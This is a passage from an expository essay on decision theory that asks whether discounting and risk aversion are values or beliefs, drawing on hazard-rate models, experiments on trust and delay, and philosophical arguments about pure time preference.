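# Discount rates and risk attitudes: part of an agent's values or part of its world model?

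## What the question is, and the concepts it needs

A discount rate measures how fast a reward loses weight in an agent's choices as it moves further into the future. A risk attitude is the agent's disposition to seek, avoid or ignore a spread of possible results when it chooses between gambles. Economists use the two to explain why people save, borrow and buy insurance, and philosophers dispute whether a rational agent may have either. The question here is whether they are part of an agent's values, meaning what it wants, or part of its world model, meaning what it believes about how the world works and how likely each result of an action is.

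Suppose two agents can each have $100 now or $110 in a year, and both take the $100. The impatient agent is certain the $110 would arrive, but it gives next year's outcomes nine tenths of the weight it gives present ones, so it values the $110 at $99. The doubtful agent cares about next year as much as today, but it thinks there is a one in ten chance that the payer will default, so it also values the $110 at $99.

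An agent may also refuse a gamble because of either its values or its beliefs. Two more agents choose a sure $40 over a coin flip that pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, although the flip would pay $50 on average if the coin were fair. One accepts that the coin is fair but has much less use for its hundredth dollar than for its first. The other values every dollar equally but suspects that the coin is loaded and has a 38% chance of heads, which makes the flip worth $38 to it. An observer who saw only these choices could not tell which agent was which.

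### Probabilities and utilities

Expected utility theory, the orthodox account of rational choice under uncertainty, keeps wants and beliefs in separate places. The agent takes each possible outcome of an act, multiplies its utility by its probability, and adds up the products:

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

The utility function u is the "values" part, and gives each outcome x a number for how much the agent wants it. The probabilities p come from the world model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), the standard view is that an agent's beliefs and its desires or values completely determine what it chooses, though not everyone accepts this. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts a third component, the rule for combining probabilities and utilities by multiplying and adding, which is not the only conceivable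 rule.

The opening cases are hard to tell apart because both agents multiply 110 by 0.9. The doubtful agent's 0.9 is a probability, while the impatient agent's is a weight on utility.

The usual method infers an agent's utilities from choices between gambles. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. Suppose Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1. If the traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4. The end points are arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to each, wouldn't change any choice. Because the method uses gambles to measure how much the traveller wants each outcome, the figure of 3/4 also reflects the traveller's attitude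 to gambling. A traveller who dislikes uncertainty would demand a better chance of Cardiff before giving up Bangkok, and the method would record this as a higher utility for Bangkok. Much of the dispute over risk aversion is about whether utilities are the right place to record that dislike.

### Discounting

The formula above has no dates in it. In 1937 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed a model that adds them: the agent multiplies the utility of each period by a discount function D(t), where t is the delay, and sums over periods. In Samuelson's version the function is exponential:

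D(t) = γ^t, with γ = 1/(1 + ρ)

Here ρ is the discount rate and γ is the discount factor, the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps with each step of delay. With γ = 0.95, a reward loses 5% of its remaining weight per step, so it keeps about 60% after ten steps and about 8% after fifty. *Time Discounting and Time Preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) reports that Samuelson thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise such a discounted sum. Economists adopted the model anyway, largely because it was simple.

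Exponential discounting has one property that matters a good deal later. The relative weight of two dates depends only on the gap between them, so postponing both rewards by the same amount never changes which one the agent prefers. Hyperbolic discounting lacks this property. Its commonest form is

D(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where a larger k means steeper discounting. The weight falls quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Take k = 0.2 per day. An agent choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110/1.2, about 92, and takes the $100. Move both rewards thirty days away and it compares 100/7, about 14.3, with 110/7.2, about 15.3, and prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirty days have passed, the agent will face the original choice and want the $100 after all. This is time inconsistency: it ranks two options one way now and the other way later, though it has learned nothing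 new.

People's answers look hyperbolic, but the human evidence is weaker than it seems. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment in which Richard Thaler asked people what later sum would be as good as $15 now. The median answers were $20 in a month, $50 in a year and $100 in ten years, which imply average annual discount rates of 345%, 120% and 19%. Both humans and pigeons show preference reversals like the one above. However, researchers in the human reversal studies asked both questions at about the same time, so they only inferred that people would change their minds a month later. When Daniel Read split a two-year delay into three eight-month stretches, he found roughly equal rates for all three. His subjects discounted more in total when he divided the interval, which no discount function can produce.

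None of these rates alone measures what an agent wants. Frederick and colleagues use "time discounting" for any reason to care less about a future consequence, including uncertainty, and "time preference" for a preference for immediate over delayed utility. Pure time preference, in this strict sense, means caring less about an outcome only because it comes later, when its probability and content stay the same. Both the impatient agent and the doubtful agent discount, but only the impatient agent has pure time preference.

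Experimenters have difficulty controlling how likely subjects think a delayed payment is. They usually tell subjects to assume that the money is certain, but it is unclear whether subjects do so, or can. In one study that Frederick and colleagues criticize, subjects who had lived through three-digit inflation had to imagine arriving to collect their earnings from a "financially solid" public institute that was temporarily short of funds, and then name a later sum that would be just as good. A high figure might reflect impatience, but it might as easily reflect doubt about an institute that had just failed to pay, or an expectation that the money would buy less by then. A later review, *Measuring Time Preferences*, likewise concludes that choices between earlier and later money depend partly on factors other than time preference.

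### Risk aversion

Risk aversion means preferring the less spread-out of two gambles that have the same average payoff in some good. An agent that takes a sure $50 over a fair coin flip for $100 or nothing is risk-averse in dollars. The standard explanation in expected utility theory is diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further dollar adds less utility than the one before. If the second $50 adds less utility than the first, the coin flip has a lower expected utility than the sure $50, so the agent takes the sure $50. The agent is still maximising an average, but of utility rather than dollars, and its risk aversion comes entirely from the curvature of its utility function u.

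The certainty equivalent puts a number on the attitude. It is the sure amount that the agent finds exactly as good as a given gamble, and the further it lies below the gamble's average payoff, the more risk-averse the agent. To calculate one, we need a particular curve. A convenient choice is constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the agent's wealth and α sets how risk-averse it is. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), an essay by a research organisation that wants developers to train AI systems toward such preferences, recommends this curve partly because existing wealth makes no difference to how the agent ranks gambles. The reason is a line of algebra. If an agent with wealth w takes a gamble X, its expected utility is 1 − e^(−αw) · E[e^(−αX)], where E stands for the probability-weighted average. Wealth enters only through the factor e^(−αw), which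 is the same for every gamble on offer, and so it cannot change their order. Now set this expression equal to the utility of w plus a sure amount CE. Wealth cancels, and what remains is

CE = −(1/α) ln E[e^(−αX)]

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) work through a case with α = 0.01 per dollar and a 50/50 chance of $100 or nothing. The average of e^(−0.01X) is 0.5 × e^(−1) + 0.5 × 1, or 0.684. The natural logarithm of 0.684 is about −0.38, and multiplying by −100 gives a certainty equivalent of about $38. The agent takes the gamble over a sure $37 and declines it for a sure $39. The agent with the loaded-coin theory valued the flip at the same amount, but for a different reason.

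The same formula makes the agent much more cautious at high stakes than at low ones. With α still at 0.01, a half-chance of $10 is worth about $4.88, close to its average of $5. A half-chance of $1,000 is worth only about $69, and raising the prize to a billion dollars would add less than a cent, because the curve has a ceiling and is already close to it at $1,000. With a smaller α, the curve levels off at larger amounts. In Forethought's example, α = 0.000001 and the agent is roughly indifferent between a sure $1,000 and a half-chance of $2,001.

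Curvature also distorts estimates of discounting. Suppose someone finds $100 this year exactly as good as $200 next year. Their discount rate on dollars is 100%. But if their utility follows the CARA curve with α = 0.01, $200 has only about 1.37 times the utility of $100. Their discount rate on utility is then about 37%, and the rest of the apparent impatience comes from diminishing marginal utility. So even if we knew that a choice to take money early came entirely from the agent's values, we would not know how much of it was pure time preference.

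### What separates a value from a belief

A belief should change with evidence. If the doubtful agent sees a bank guarantee for the $110, it should switch to waiting. The impatient agent can read the same guarantee, believe it, and still take the $100. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume call this a difference in "direction of fit". As *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* (2010) puts the idea, a belief tends to disappear when it appears false to the agent, while a desire persists when the agent sees that the world does not match it.

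A belief can also be accurate or inaccurate. If payers of this sort keep 99 promises in 100, the doubtful agent's estimate of one default in ten is wrong. The impatient agent's weight of nine tenths is not an estimate of anything, so the payers' record cannot show it to be wrong. Hume wrote that a desire lacks "any representative quality". In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) take this phrase as the source of the modern view. According to the topic summary in PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, beliefs function to represent the world accurately, and desires function to make the world fit them.

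Last, an agent has no reason to protect a belief from correction, but it often has a reason to protect a value. Suppose someone offers to tell the doubtful agent, before it chooses, whether the payer will default. The agent expects to learn with probability 0.9 that the payer will pay, in which case it will wait for the $110, and with probability 0.1 that the payer will default, in which case it will take the $100. That averages $109, against $100 without the information, so it should welcome the offer. Now suppose someone offers the impatient agent a treatment that would make it care about next year as much as today. After the treatment it would give up the $100 to wait for the $110, which it now values at $99, so by its present standard it would lose a dollar.

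These marks are disputed. Sobel and Copp reject direction-of-fit accounts altogether, and *Direction of Fit Accounts of Belief and Desire Revisited* argues that it is unclear what sort of contrary appearance the account refers to. The marks also fit some ordinary cases badly. People keep beliefs despite the evidence, and they lose the desire for a glass of milk when they learn that the milk is sour. The evidence mark therefore works better as a claim about how beliefs should respond to evidence than as a prediction of how they will.

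The rule that an agent protects its values from correction also has an exception. One would expect a value to be reflectively stable, meaning that an agent able to examine and change itself would keep it. Forethought thinks that CARA preferences seem to be reflectively stable, and Dhoot and colleagues say they "plausibly" are. A hyperbolic discounter's preferences may well not be. Thirty days ahead, it wants to wait for the $110, but it can foresee that it will take the $100 when the day comes. It therefore has a reason to commit itself to waiting, or to change how it will discount by then. Yet its discounting may be as much a part of its values as the impatient agent's is.

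### The answers on offer

The simplest answer is that discounting and risk aversion are values. The agent cares less about later outcomes, or less about its hundredth dollar than its first, without being wrong about any fact. They could instead be beliefs. A constant chance per year that the agent or its reward will cease to exist shrinks later rewards exactly as a discount factor does, and an agent may refuse a gamble because it distrusts the stated odds. Others see a third kind of attitude, as in Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility, which adds to probabilities and utilities a separate function for how the agent weighs risk. The dispositions may also be by-products of limited computation. Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk anticipated this idea in 1889 when he argued that people form an incomplete picture of their future wants, as did Arthur Pigou in 1920 when he blamed a defective "telescopic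 faculty". Finally, there may be no fact of the matter. The position that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls formalism leaves this possibility open. It treats a utility function as only a convenient way to represent preferences, so the question of whether a given 0.9 is a weight or a probability may have no answer.

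## Discounting as a belief about whether the future will arrive

An agent that cares equally about every date still has a reason to discount, because delayed rewards sometimes fail to arrive. Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, give the example of a blackbird waiting beside a raspberry bush for the fruit to ripen. A flock of crows, which don't care about ripeness, may strip the bush first. The blackbird should therefore treat the ripe berries as worth less than the calories in them. It should discount at the crows' hazard rate, the probability per unit of time that they arrive, given that they haven't come yet. A creditor has the same reason to discount and, in an example from *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, ought to ask for an interest rate that matches the debtor's chance of default per unit of time.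 If all discounting is like this, a discount rate is a forecast and belongs in the world model.

### A hazard rate that acts as a discount factor

The case rests on an exact equivalence. Take an agent that adds up its rewards at face value for as long as it exists, and suppose that after each step it has a constant probability 1 − γ of ceasing to exist. It collects the first reward, r₀, for certain. It collects r₁ only if it survives one step, which has probability γ, and r₂ only if it survives two, which has probability γ × γ. In general it collects r_t with probability γ^t, so its expected total is

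r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

An agent that expects to live forever and has a discount factor of γ would compute the same sum. It would therefore give every plan the same score as the agent with no time preference does, and make the same choices.

Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, cite Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook on Markov decision processes for this result. A Markov decision process describes a problem by its states, the actions available in each, the reward for each action, and the probability of each next state. We can turn a discounted process into one with a hazard by adding a terminal state that gives no reward and has no exit. We then multiply every existing transition probability by the discount factor, γ, and assign the remaining 1 − γ to the terminal state. For example, if γ is 0.95 and an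 action leads to state A with probability 0.7 and to state B with probability 0.3, then in the new process it leads to A with probability 0.665, to B with probability 0.285, and to the terminal state with probability 0.05. The agent can now add up its rewards without discounting them.

The equation that defines the value V of a state s shows why the two processes agree:

V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

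Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Since the product is the same either way, we can read γ as multiplying V(s′), so that the agent cares less about whatever comes next, or as multiplying p(s′ | s, a), so that the agent thinks each next state less likely.

A programmer who includes a discount factor γ in a problem may mean either of these things, or neither. Dewanto and Gallagher separate environments with an "inherent notion of discounting" from the rest. In the first group, γ stands for the time value of rewards or for a chance of termination that the agent doesn't control, such as an engine failure or someone shutting down a robot. In the rest, people add γ for mathematical reasons, mainly to keep an endless sum of rewards finite, so it doesn't express a belief about the future.

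### When the agent learns something about the hazard

Discounting for a hazard and discounting from pure time preference lead to the same choices only while the agent's estimate of the hazard stays the same. At a hazard of 5% per step, a reward 20 steps away has a weight of 0.95^20, or about 0.36. An agent offered 5 units of reward now or 10 in 20 steps takes the 5, because the 10 are worth only about 3.6 to it. If it then learns that the hazard is 1%, the weight rises to 0.99^20, or about 0.82, and it should wait for the 10, which are now worth about 8.2. An agent with a discount factor of 0.95 per step from pure time preference also starts out by taking the 5. But its discount never reflected any doubt that the 10 would come, so its weight stays at 0.36 after it learns the same thing.

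An agent can have both a pure time preference and a belief that the future may not arrive. The weights multiply, so a pure time discount factor of 0.97 and a hazard of 2% give an overall discount factor of about 0.95. Halevy (2005), in *Diminishing Impatience*, points out that an outside observer can see only the combined rate.

One well-known discount rate is explicitly a forecast. The Stern Review, a 2006 report to the British government on the economics of climate change, used a pure time preference rate of 0.1% a year. Nicholas Stern, who led it, held that the welfare of later generations matters as much as ours, so he discounted their welfare only for the chance that humanity becomes extinct, which he put at 0.1% a year. (He discounted later consumption further because he expected later generations to be richer.) At that rate, welfare a century from now keeps about 90% of its weight.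 Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 1% a year should lower that to 37%, and could argue with Stern about the risk as they would about any other probability.

Suppose they cannot settle the argument, and we give each estimate a probability of one half. The weight on welfare a thousand years from now is supposed to be the probability that anyone is still there. That probability is about 0.37 if the risk is 0.1% a year and almost nothing if it is 1%, so the average is about 0.18. Discounting at the average of the two rates, 0.55% a year, would give a weight of 0.004, some 45 times smaller. If humanity does last a thousand years, the risk was almost certainly the lower one, so an agent that is unsure of a constant hazard should discount the far future at a lower rate than the near future. Dasgupta and Maskin note that the economist Martin Weitzman used the same mathematics to argue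 for declining discount rates in public investment.

### Hyperbolic discounting from an uncertain hazard

A discount rate that falls with delay is also characteristic of hyperbolic discounting. A known, constant hazard gives exponential discounting, but experimental subjects choose as if the hazard fell with delay. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that they could be reasoning correctly about a constant hazard rate that they don't know.

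Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, give a general version. Write λ for the hazard rate in continuous time, so that a reward survives to time t with probability e^(−λt). The agent doesn't know λ, and its beliefs about it follow a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves over positive numbers with two parameters, α and β (this α is unrelated to the one in CARA):

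p(λ) = β^α λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) / Γ(α)

The average of this distribution is α/β, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To find the probability S(t) that the reward survives to time t, we average e^(−λt) over the agent's beliefs:

S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) p(λ) dλ = (β^α / Γ(α)) ∫ λ^(α−1) e^(−(β+t)λ) dλ

The last integral is the one that normalises a gamma distribution, with β + t in place of β, so it equals Γ(α)/(β + t)^α. The constants cancel and leave

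S(t) = (1 + t/β)^(−α)

With α = 1 this is the ordinary hyperbolic curve 1/(1 + kt), where k is 1/β. The hyperbolic discounter described earlier, with k = 0.2 per day, weights later rewards exactly as an agent with no time preference would if its average estimate of the hazard were 0.2 per day and it were very uncertain about that estimate. If the reward is still there at time t, updating by Bayes' rule replaces β with β + t, and the expected hazard becomes α/(β + t). After thirty days it has fallen from 0.2 to about 0.03.

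The same reasoning applies to people who also have some pure time preference. Cavatorta and Groom (2019), in *Hyperbolic discounting in the absence of credibility*, model an experimental subject with a constant rate of pure time preference who suspects that promised payments will shrink with delay, at a rate she doesn't know. In one of their illustrations, the pure rate is 1% and her estimates of the shrinkage rate average 4%. If she is risk-neutral, she discounts short delays at about 5% and longer delays at a lower rate. An experimenter who is sure that the payments will arrive in full would wrongly conclude that her time preference itself is hyperbolic.

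Distrust is a more natural source of hyperbolic discounting than mortality, because a falling hazard is more plausible for broken promises than for death. Halevy suggests that someone who has kept a promise for a year is less likely to break it in the following week than they were in the first week. But after childhood, people's risk of dying rises with age. Halevy's answer is that people do not know how frail they are. Each year a person survives is evidence that she is less frail than she might have been, and her expected hazard can fall if this evidence outweighs the effect of ageing.

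### Why survival should not change a plan

The belief reading explains why someone would discount a distant day less than a near one, but not why they would change their mind as the distant day gets closer. The hyperbolic discounter with k = 0.2 per day plans to wait for $110 on day 31 but takes the $100 when day 30 comes. An agent that has no time preference, and uses the same curve to forecast whether each reward will survive, also plans to wait, since the $100 has a 1/7 chance of surviving to day 30 and the $110 has a 1/7.2 chance of surviving to day 31. But if the offer still stands on day 30, this agent has learned that the hazard is probably low. The chance that the $110 survives one more day is now 35/36, so it is worth about $107 and the agent still waits.

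This holds for any hazard. An agent that has survived to time k and updates correctly gives a later time t the weight S(t)/S(k). Updating divides all its original weights by the same number, so their ratios and its ranking of plans stay the same. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, prove more generally that an agent never changes its plans if and only if its weights at each age are a constant multiple of its original weights for the same dates. For agents that discount for both hazard and pure time preference, Halevy proves that one that updates by Bayes' rule keeps to its plans if and only if its pure time preference is exponential, whatever pattern the hazard follows.

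Dasgupta and Maskin go further and say that Sozou's agent should become "even more resolved" to keep its plan as the date approaches, because the hazard it expects has fallen. This seems mistaken for a choice between two fixed dates. The $110 beats the $100 only if it survives from day 30 to day 31, and the agent believed from the beginning that, if the $110 lasted until day 30, the risk of losing it in that interval would be 1 in 36. Halevy's result implies that the agent's resolve should stay the same.

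Real reversals would therefore be strong evidence that something besides the hazard affects the agent's choices. Demand for commitment would be too, since an agent that expects to keep its plan has no reason to restrict its later options. The evidence on both is mixed. People have put savings into Christmas accounts that they cannot easily draw on, and Dasgupta and Maskin cite an experiment in which pigeons learned to commit themselves to the patient option. But Halevy cites an experiment that found quite limited demand for commitment devices. The studies that seem to show reversals in people asked about near and distant delays at about the same time, and an uncertain hazard can explain the answers.

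Even a real reversal could come from a belief, if the agent is unsure *when* the reward will arrive. Dasgupta and Maskin model this with their blackbird, which can guard only one of two bushes. Suppose the hazard rate from crows is 0.1 per day. The raspberries are worth 100 calories and will most likely ripen on day 5; the blackberries are worth 140 and will most likely ripen on day 10. For both bushes, each day before the likely date carries a 5% chance of early ripening. On day 0 the model values the raspberries at about 65 and the blackberries at 70, so the bird guards the blackberries. By day 5, if neither has ripened early, the raspberries are ready and worth 100, while the blackberries are worth only about 93, so the bird should switch. Much of the blackberries' value on day 0 came from the chance that they would ripen early, and half of that chance is gone after five days without ripe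 fruit.

The bird isn't time-inconsistent in the sense used here, because it has learned something new. A reversal counts against the belief reading only when the payment dates are fixed and the agent knows them. Dasgupta and Maskin accept that reversals happen in such cases too. They argue that evolution shaped animals' urges for typical situations, so the urges can misfire in unusual ones. But if a pigeon is impatient because its ancestors faced uncertain food, and it stays impatient when its own food is certain, the ancestral hazard explains its impatience without the pigeon forecasting anything. Its impatience doesn't respond to evidence, so by that test it looks more like a value than a belief.

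### Experiments on doubt and waiting

If discounting is a forecast, people should discount more when they trust the payer less. Michaelson, de la Vega and colleagues (2013), in *Delaying gratification depends on social trust*, tested this in two online experiments. Earlier researchers had found that children and animals wait less after an experimenter breaks a promise. But the broken promise might also have put them in a bad mood or weakened their self-control. So Michaelson and colleagues varied how trustworthy the payer seemed without giving or withholding any rewards.

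In the first experiment, 78 adults read short descriptions of a trustworthy, an untrustworthy and a neutral character. They then answered 63 questions about whether they would take a smaller sum from one of these characters now or a larger sum in 10 to 75 days. They chose to wait least often for the untrustworthy character. The gap between the untrustworthy and neutral characters was about three times the gap between the neutral and trustworthy ones (1.48 against 0.49 in log-odds).

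These participants had seen all three characters and rated their trustworthiness before choosing, so they might have guessed the study's purpose. In the second experiment, each person read about only one character, shown with a matching computer-generated face, and gave the ratings at the end. The 138 people in the analysis chose between $5 now and $11 to $34 after 4 to 150 days. Those who read about the untrustworthy character discounted more steeply than the others, but the trustworthy and neutral groups did not differ detectably.

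These results are good evidence that doubt about payment causes some discounting, but weaker evidence that it causes most of it. The money was hypothetical, and people may dislike waiting on someone unpleasant. The lack of a difference between the trustworthy and neutral groups is also hard to explain on the strongest belief reading. People may have already trusted the neutral character enough, in which case the remaining discounting had another cause. Or a short description of a trustworthy character may not remove the doubts people have about any stranger.

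Children waiting for real treats show a similar effect. In *Does promising facilitate children's delay of gratification in interdependent contexts?*, five- and six-year-olds waited longer before eating a treat when a partner promised to wait too than when the partner sounded unsure. The researchers ran the sessions online, with waits of up to ten minutes.

Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, asked people for the forecast directly. Thirty-one students at the University of Tokyo made hypothetical choices between smaller immediate sums and 1,000 yen after delays of one week to 25 years. They then stated how likely they thought they were to get the money after each delay. A hyperbola fitted the decline in their stated probabilities better than an exponential did, as Sozou's theory requires. Students whose probabilities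 fell faster also tended to discount more steeply, with a rank correlation of 0.47.

Takahashi and colleagues nevertheless concluded that doubt does not fully explain the discounting. If it did, a student who strongly marked down a gamble with a 60% chance of paying out would also strongly mark down a delayed payment that she thought 60% likely to arrive. The two markdowns were not significantly correlated, though with about thirty students the test could easily have missed a moderate correlation.

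A second problem is that the students discounted less than their stated doubts would justify. They put the chance of receiving money after a year at about 60%, and they valued gambles at close to their average payoff. If their discounting reflected only those doubts, 1,000 yen in a year should have been worth about 600 yen to them, but their median discount rate implies that it was worth about 850. Impatience cannot explain the difference, because it would have made them discount more. The percentages they wrote down were most likely not the beliefs that guided their choices, since the instructions had told them to choose as if the money were real. Asking people for their forecasts may therefore be a poor way to find out how much of their discounting comes from their beliefs about the future.

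### What a hazard rate leaves out

A cleaner test would be to make payment certain and check whether people still discounted. Experimenters have tried to get close to this. Cavatorta and Groom describe a study that paid students through their university's trusted internal mail. Another common remedy is to delay the earlier payment too, so that both options require trust. That removes doubt that applies equally to both dates, but not doubt that grows with the delay, as doubt usually does.

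Pure time preference is the obvious explanation for any discounting that remains after these precautions. A defender of the belief reading can reply that the subjects still had some doubt. Halevy asks how anyone could be "absolutely certain" that a promise of a future reward will be kept, and adds that his argument doesn't need people to be conscious of the uncertainty. The reply is fair for any single experiment, but it can't be the answer to all of them. If we infer the hazard from the discounting and then explain the discounting by the hazard, no result could count against the theory. The belief reading is testable only when we can estimate the hazard separately, or change it and see whether the discounting changes too.

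A single discount factor is also a poor fit for risks that depend on what the agent does. Suppose a robot can reach a reward of 100 by a short route of two steps or a long route of six. Each step of the short route carries a 20% chance of destroying the robot, and each step of the long route carries a 1% chance. A discount factor of 0.95 gives the short route a value of about 90 and the long route about 74, so the robot takes the short route, even though its chance of surviving is 64% on that route and 94% on the long one. More generally, Dewanto and Gallagher point out that a constant discount factor may misrepresent termination whenever the chance of termination depends on the agent's state or actions. The Stern Review's fixed rate has the same limitation, since climate policy might change the risk of extinction.

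Someone who thinks discounting is a belief can accept this objection, because it is only an objection to storing the forecast in γ. Lattimore and Hutter describe an alternative, which is to drop the discount function and let the model of the environment represent the risks of delay. The robot would then see that the long route is safer, and it could also see a reason to give up some reward for a lower hazard. But without a discount function, the agent's total expected reward may be infinite. Schultheis and colleagues show that this happens when α is 1 or less, as in Sozou's hyperbola, if the agent expects at least some fixed positive reward at every moment it survives. Such an agent could not use its expected total to choose between a plan that yields a reward of 1 a day and a plan that yields 2. To rank them, it would have to believe that its rewards will eventually dwindle or that its survival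 chances fall faster, or else discount for some reason other than a forecast.

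## Discounting as a preference in its own right

An agent may also care less about outcomes just because they come later, like the impatient agent in the opening example. This kind of discounting is part of the agent's values, and the remaining dispute is whether that value is defensible.

### Preferences that answer to no evidence

The case for treating time preference as a value usually starts from Hume, who claimed that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. Someone could have that preference without being mistaken about either outcome, so Hume thought reason had nothing to correct. According to the preprint *A Derivation of Exponential Temporal Discounting from Temporal Neutrality*, modern economists follow him. They criticise sets of preferences for being inconsistent, but not a preference on its own. By that standard,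 preferring sooner to later is a matter of taste and is not irrational in itself.

Marginal Revolution's *Why zero temporal discounting within a life is less plausible* (2019) gives the example of a basketball fan who cares more about how the New York Knicks do in 2022 than in 2030. The post grants that this preference may be irrational, but argues that caring about the Knicks at all is irrational too. Preference utilitarianism, which judges acts by how far they satisfy people's preferences, counts both preferences. The post doesn't extend the argument to later generations. That case differs because a generation that trades its descendants' welfare for its own does so at other people's expense, while a fan who trades Knicks wins in 2030 for wins in 2022 gets what she herself prefers.

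Hume's claim implies that a time preference can't be a factual error, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to have the preference, or to respect it when it leaves someone else worse off.

### The objection that dates do not matter

Most philosophers who have written on the subject think later people's welfare should count in full. Lloyd's (2021) *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations* lists more than twenty works that reject discounting it for time alone, although Lloyd disagrees with them. The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey called discounting for time "ethically indefensible". Simon Caney argues that a person's place in time does not affect how deserving she is or how pressing her needs are. Many philosophers also reject discounting for time alone within a single life. John Rawls, following Henry Sidgwick, held that rationality requires "an impartial concern for all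 parts of our life". He allowed people to give a later good less weight because it is less certain or because they will enjoy it less, but not merely because it is later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, illustrated the objection with numbers in 2008. He accepted discounting for inflation, for lost investment returns and for catastrophes that might kill the people one hopes to help, but he rejected a discount rate in "our pure preferences". He thought that treating clean water for a poor family in 2008 as 5% more important than clean water for a similar family in 2009 was as discriminatory as treating people differently by race. He calculated that, at 5% a year, sparing one person from torture now would justify torturing 168 people in a hundred years, or a googol (10^100) people in 4,490 years.

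The figures are right if each year removes 5% of the remaining weight. After a century, a person keeps 0.95^100 of her weight, or about 0.00592. The combined weight of 168 such people is 0.995, just short of one person today, and 169 victims would outweigh that person. (If 5% means dividing by 1.05 each year, the figure is 131.) A lower rate only postpones the result. At 1% a year, one person today outweighs just two people a century from now, but outweighs a googol people about 23,000 years from now.

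Yudkowsky also applied the discount rate to the past. He argued that anyone who would refuse to burn some 1.2 billion people today to save Giordano Bruno from the stake in 1600 does not have a 5% discount rate in their pure preferences. This is a good argument against someone who thinks that earlier people simply matter more, but it is weaker against someone who cares about nearness to the present, because they would also discount Bruno, who died four centuries ago.

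People's attitudes to the past are also hard to reconcile with complete neutrality about time. Derek Parfit, who opposed discounting the welfare of later generations, described cases in which people would rather have a large pain behind them than a small one ahead. If Rawls is right that position in time alone is no reason to care more or less about something, this preference is irrational too, but many philosophers are reluctant to say so.

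### A value, but a bad one?

Most of these critics agree with the Humean that pure time preference is a value. Yudkowsky, for example, compares it with racial discrimination. A person can care less about members of another race without holding any false belief about them, and the objection is to what he cares about. Likewise, Yudkowsky and an economist who discounts at 5% could agree that the 5% is a weight on utility and disagree only about whether anyone should have it. In *'Pure' Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias* (2021), the philosopher Preston Greene argues that people who favour temporal neutrality regard discounting as rationally impermissible and treat a rate of zero as the standard. They too are judging a preference, rather than claiming that it is really a forecast.

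Ramsey is a partial exception, because he added that discounting arises "merely from the weakness of the imagination". Lloyd cites psychological research in which people often imagined a future pleasure or pain as less intense than the same event in the present. If someone takes less care to avoid next year's toothache because she pictures it as milder than it will be, she is making a mistake, and a more accurate picture should remove her discount. Someone who already pictures the toothache perfectly, but minds it less because it is a year away, would still discount it. So where Ramsey's explanation is correct, the apparent value is an error about the future.

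### Whether nearness can strengthen a duty

Lloyd defends time preference on moral grounds. According to his view, Robust Temporalism, nearness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. In his main example, a woman shut in a bunker can deactivate only one of two missile launchers. One missile will destroy a town of 5,000 people in five days, and the other will destroy a town of 6,000 in seventy years. Many of the people Lloyd has asked think she should save the 5,000. If the duty grows in proportion to the number of lives, that answer requires a discount rate of only about 0.26% a year.

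Lloyd argues that weak imagination can't explain this intuition. People may picture their own old age dimly, but the residents of both towns are strangers to them. He also stipulates that society will change little in seventy years, so that the later town is no harder to picture than the earlier one.

There is little survey evidence on this. Caney cites a 2003 study by Shane Frederick in which 64% of respondents said that a death from pollution in 100 years would be as bad as one next year. Lloyd replies that his view concerns whom one must save first, which is a separate question from how bad a death is. Other answers in the study support Lloyd. The median respondent thought that a programme would have to save 324 lives in 100 years to be as good as one that saves 100 this year, which implies a rate of about 1.2% a year. And 54% preferred saving 100 people now and 50 in 25 years to saving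 55 now and 105 in 25 years, although the second programme saves ten more. Frederick warned that such questions may suggest to respondents that later lives count for less, and that respondents may doubt whether the later lives would be saved, in which case some of their apparent time preference is a forecast.

Lloyd also offers a theory of why nearness in time should matter, which the intuition about missiles doesn't explain. People commonly think their relationships with friends, relatives and compatriots give them stronger duties to them than to strangers, and Lloyd argues that nearness in time creates a relationship too. He defines an agent's region of moral concern as everything the agent could still causally affect. An event thirty years from now is in the region of the woman in the bunker, and in five days it will also be in the region of the first town's residents. For the second town's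 residents in seventy years, it will be in the past. The woman and the first town therefore share responsibility for decades of events that the second town can't affect, and Lloyd thinks this shared responsibility could give her a stronger duty to the first town.

The proposal is ingenious, but the relationship it relies on is weak. Friends have usually done something together, whereas the woman and the townspeople share only a stretch of future that each could in principle affect. Lloyd admits he can't yet define how much two regions overlap, which is hard to do if the future has no end. The theory also doesn't cover beings with no moral duties, such as animals, since they have no region of moral concern. If the theory provides the only ground for discounting, a dog's suffering in seventy years should count as much as a dog's suffering next week.

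### What consistency demands

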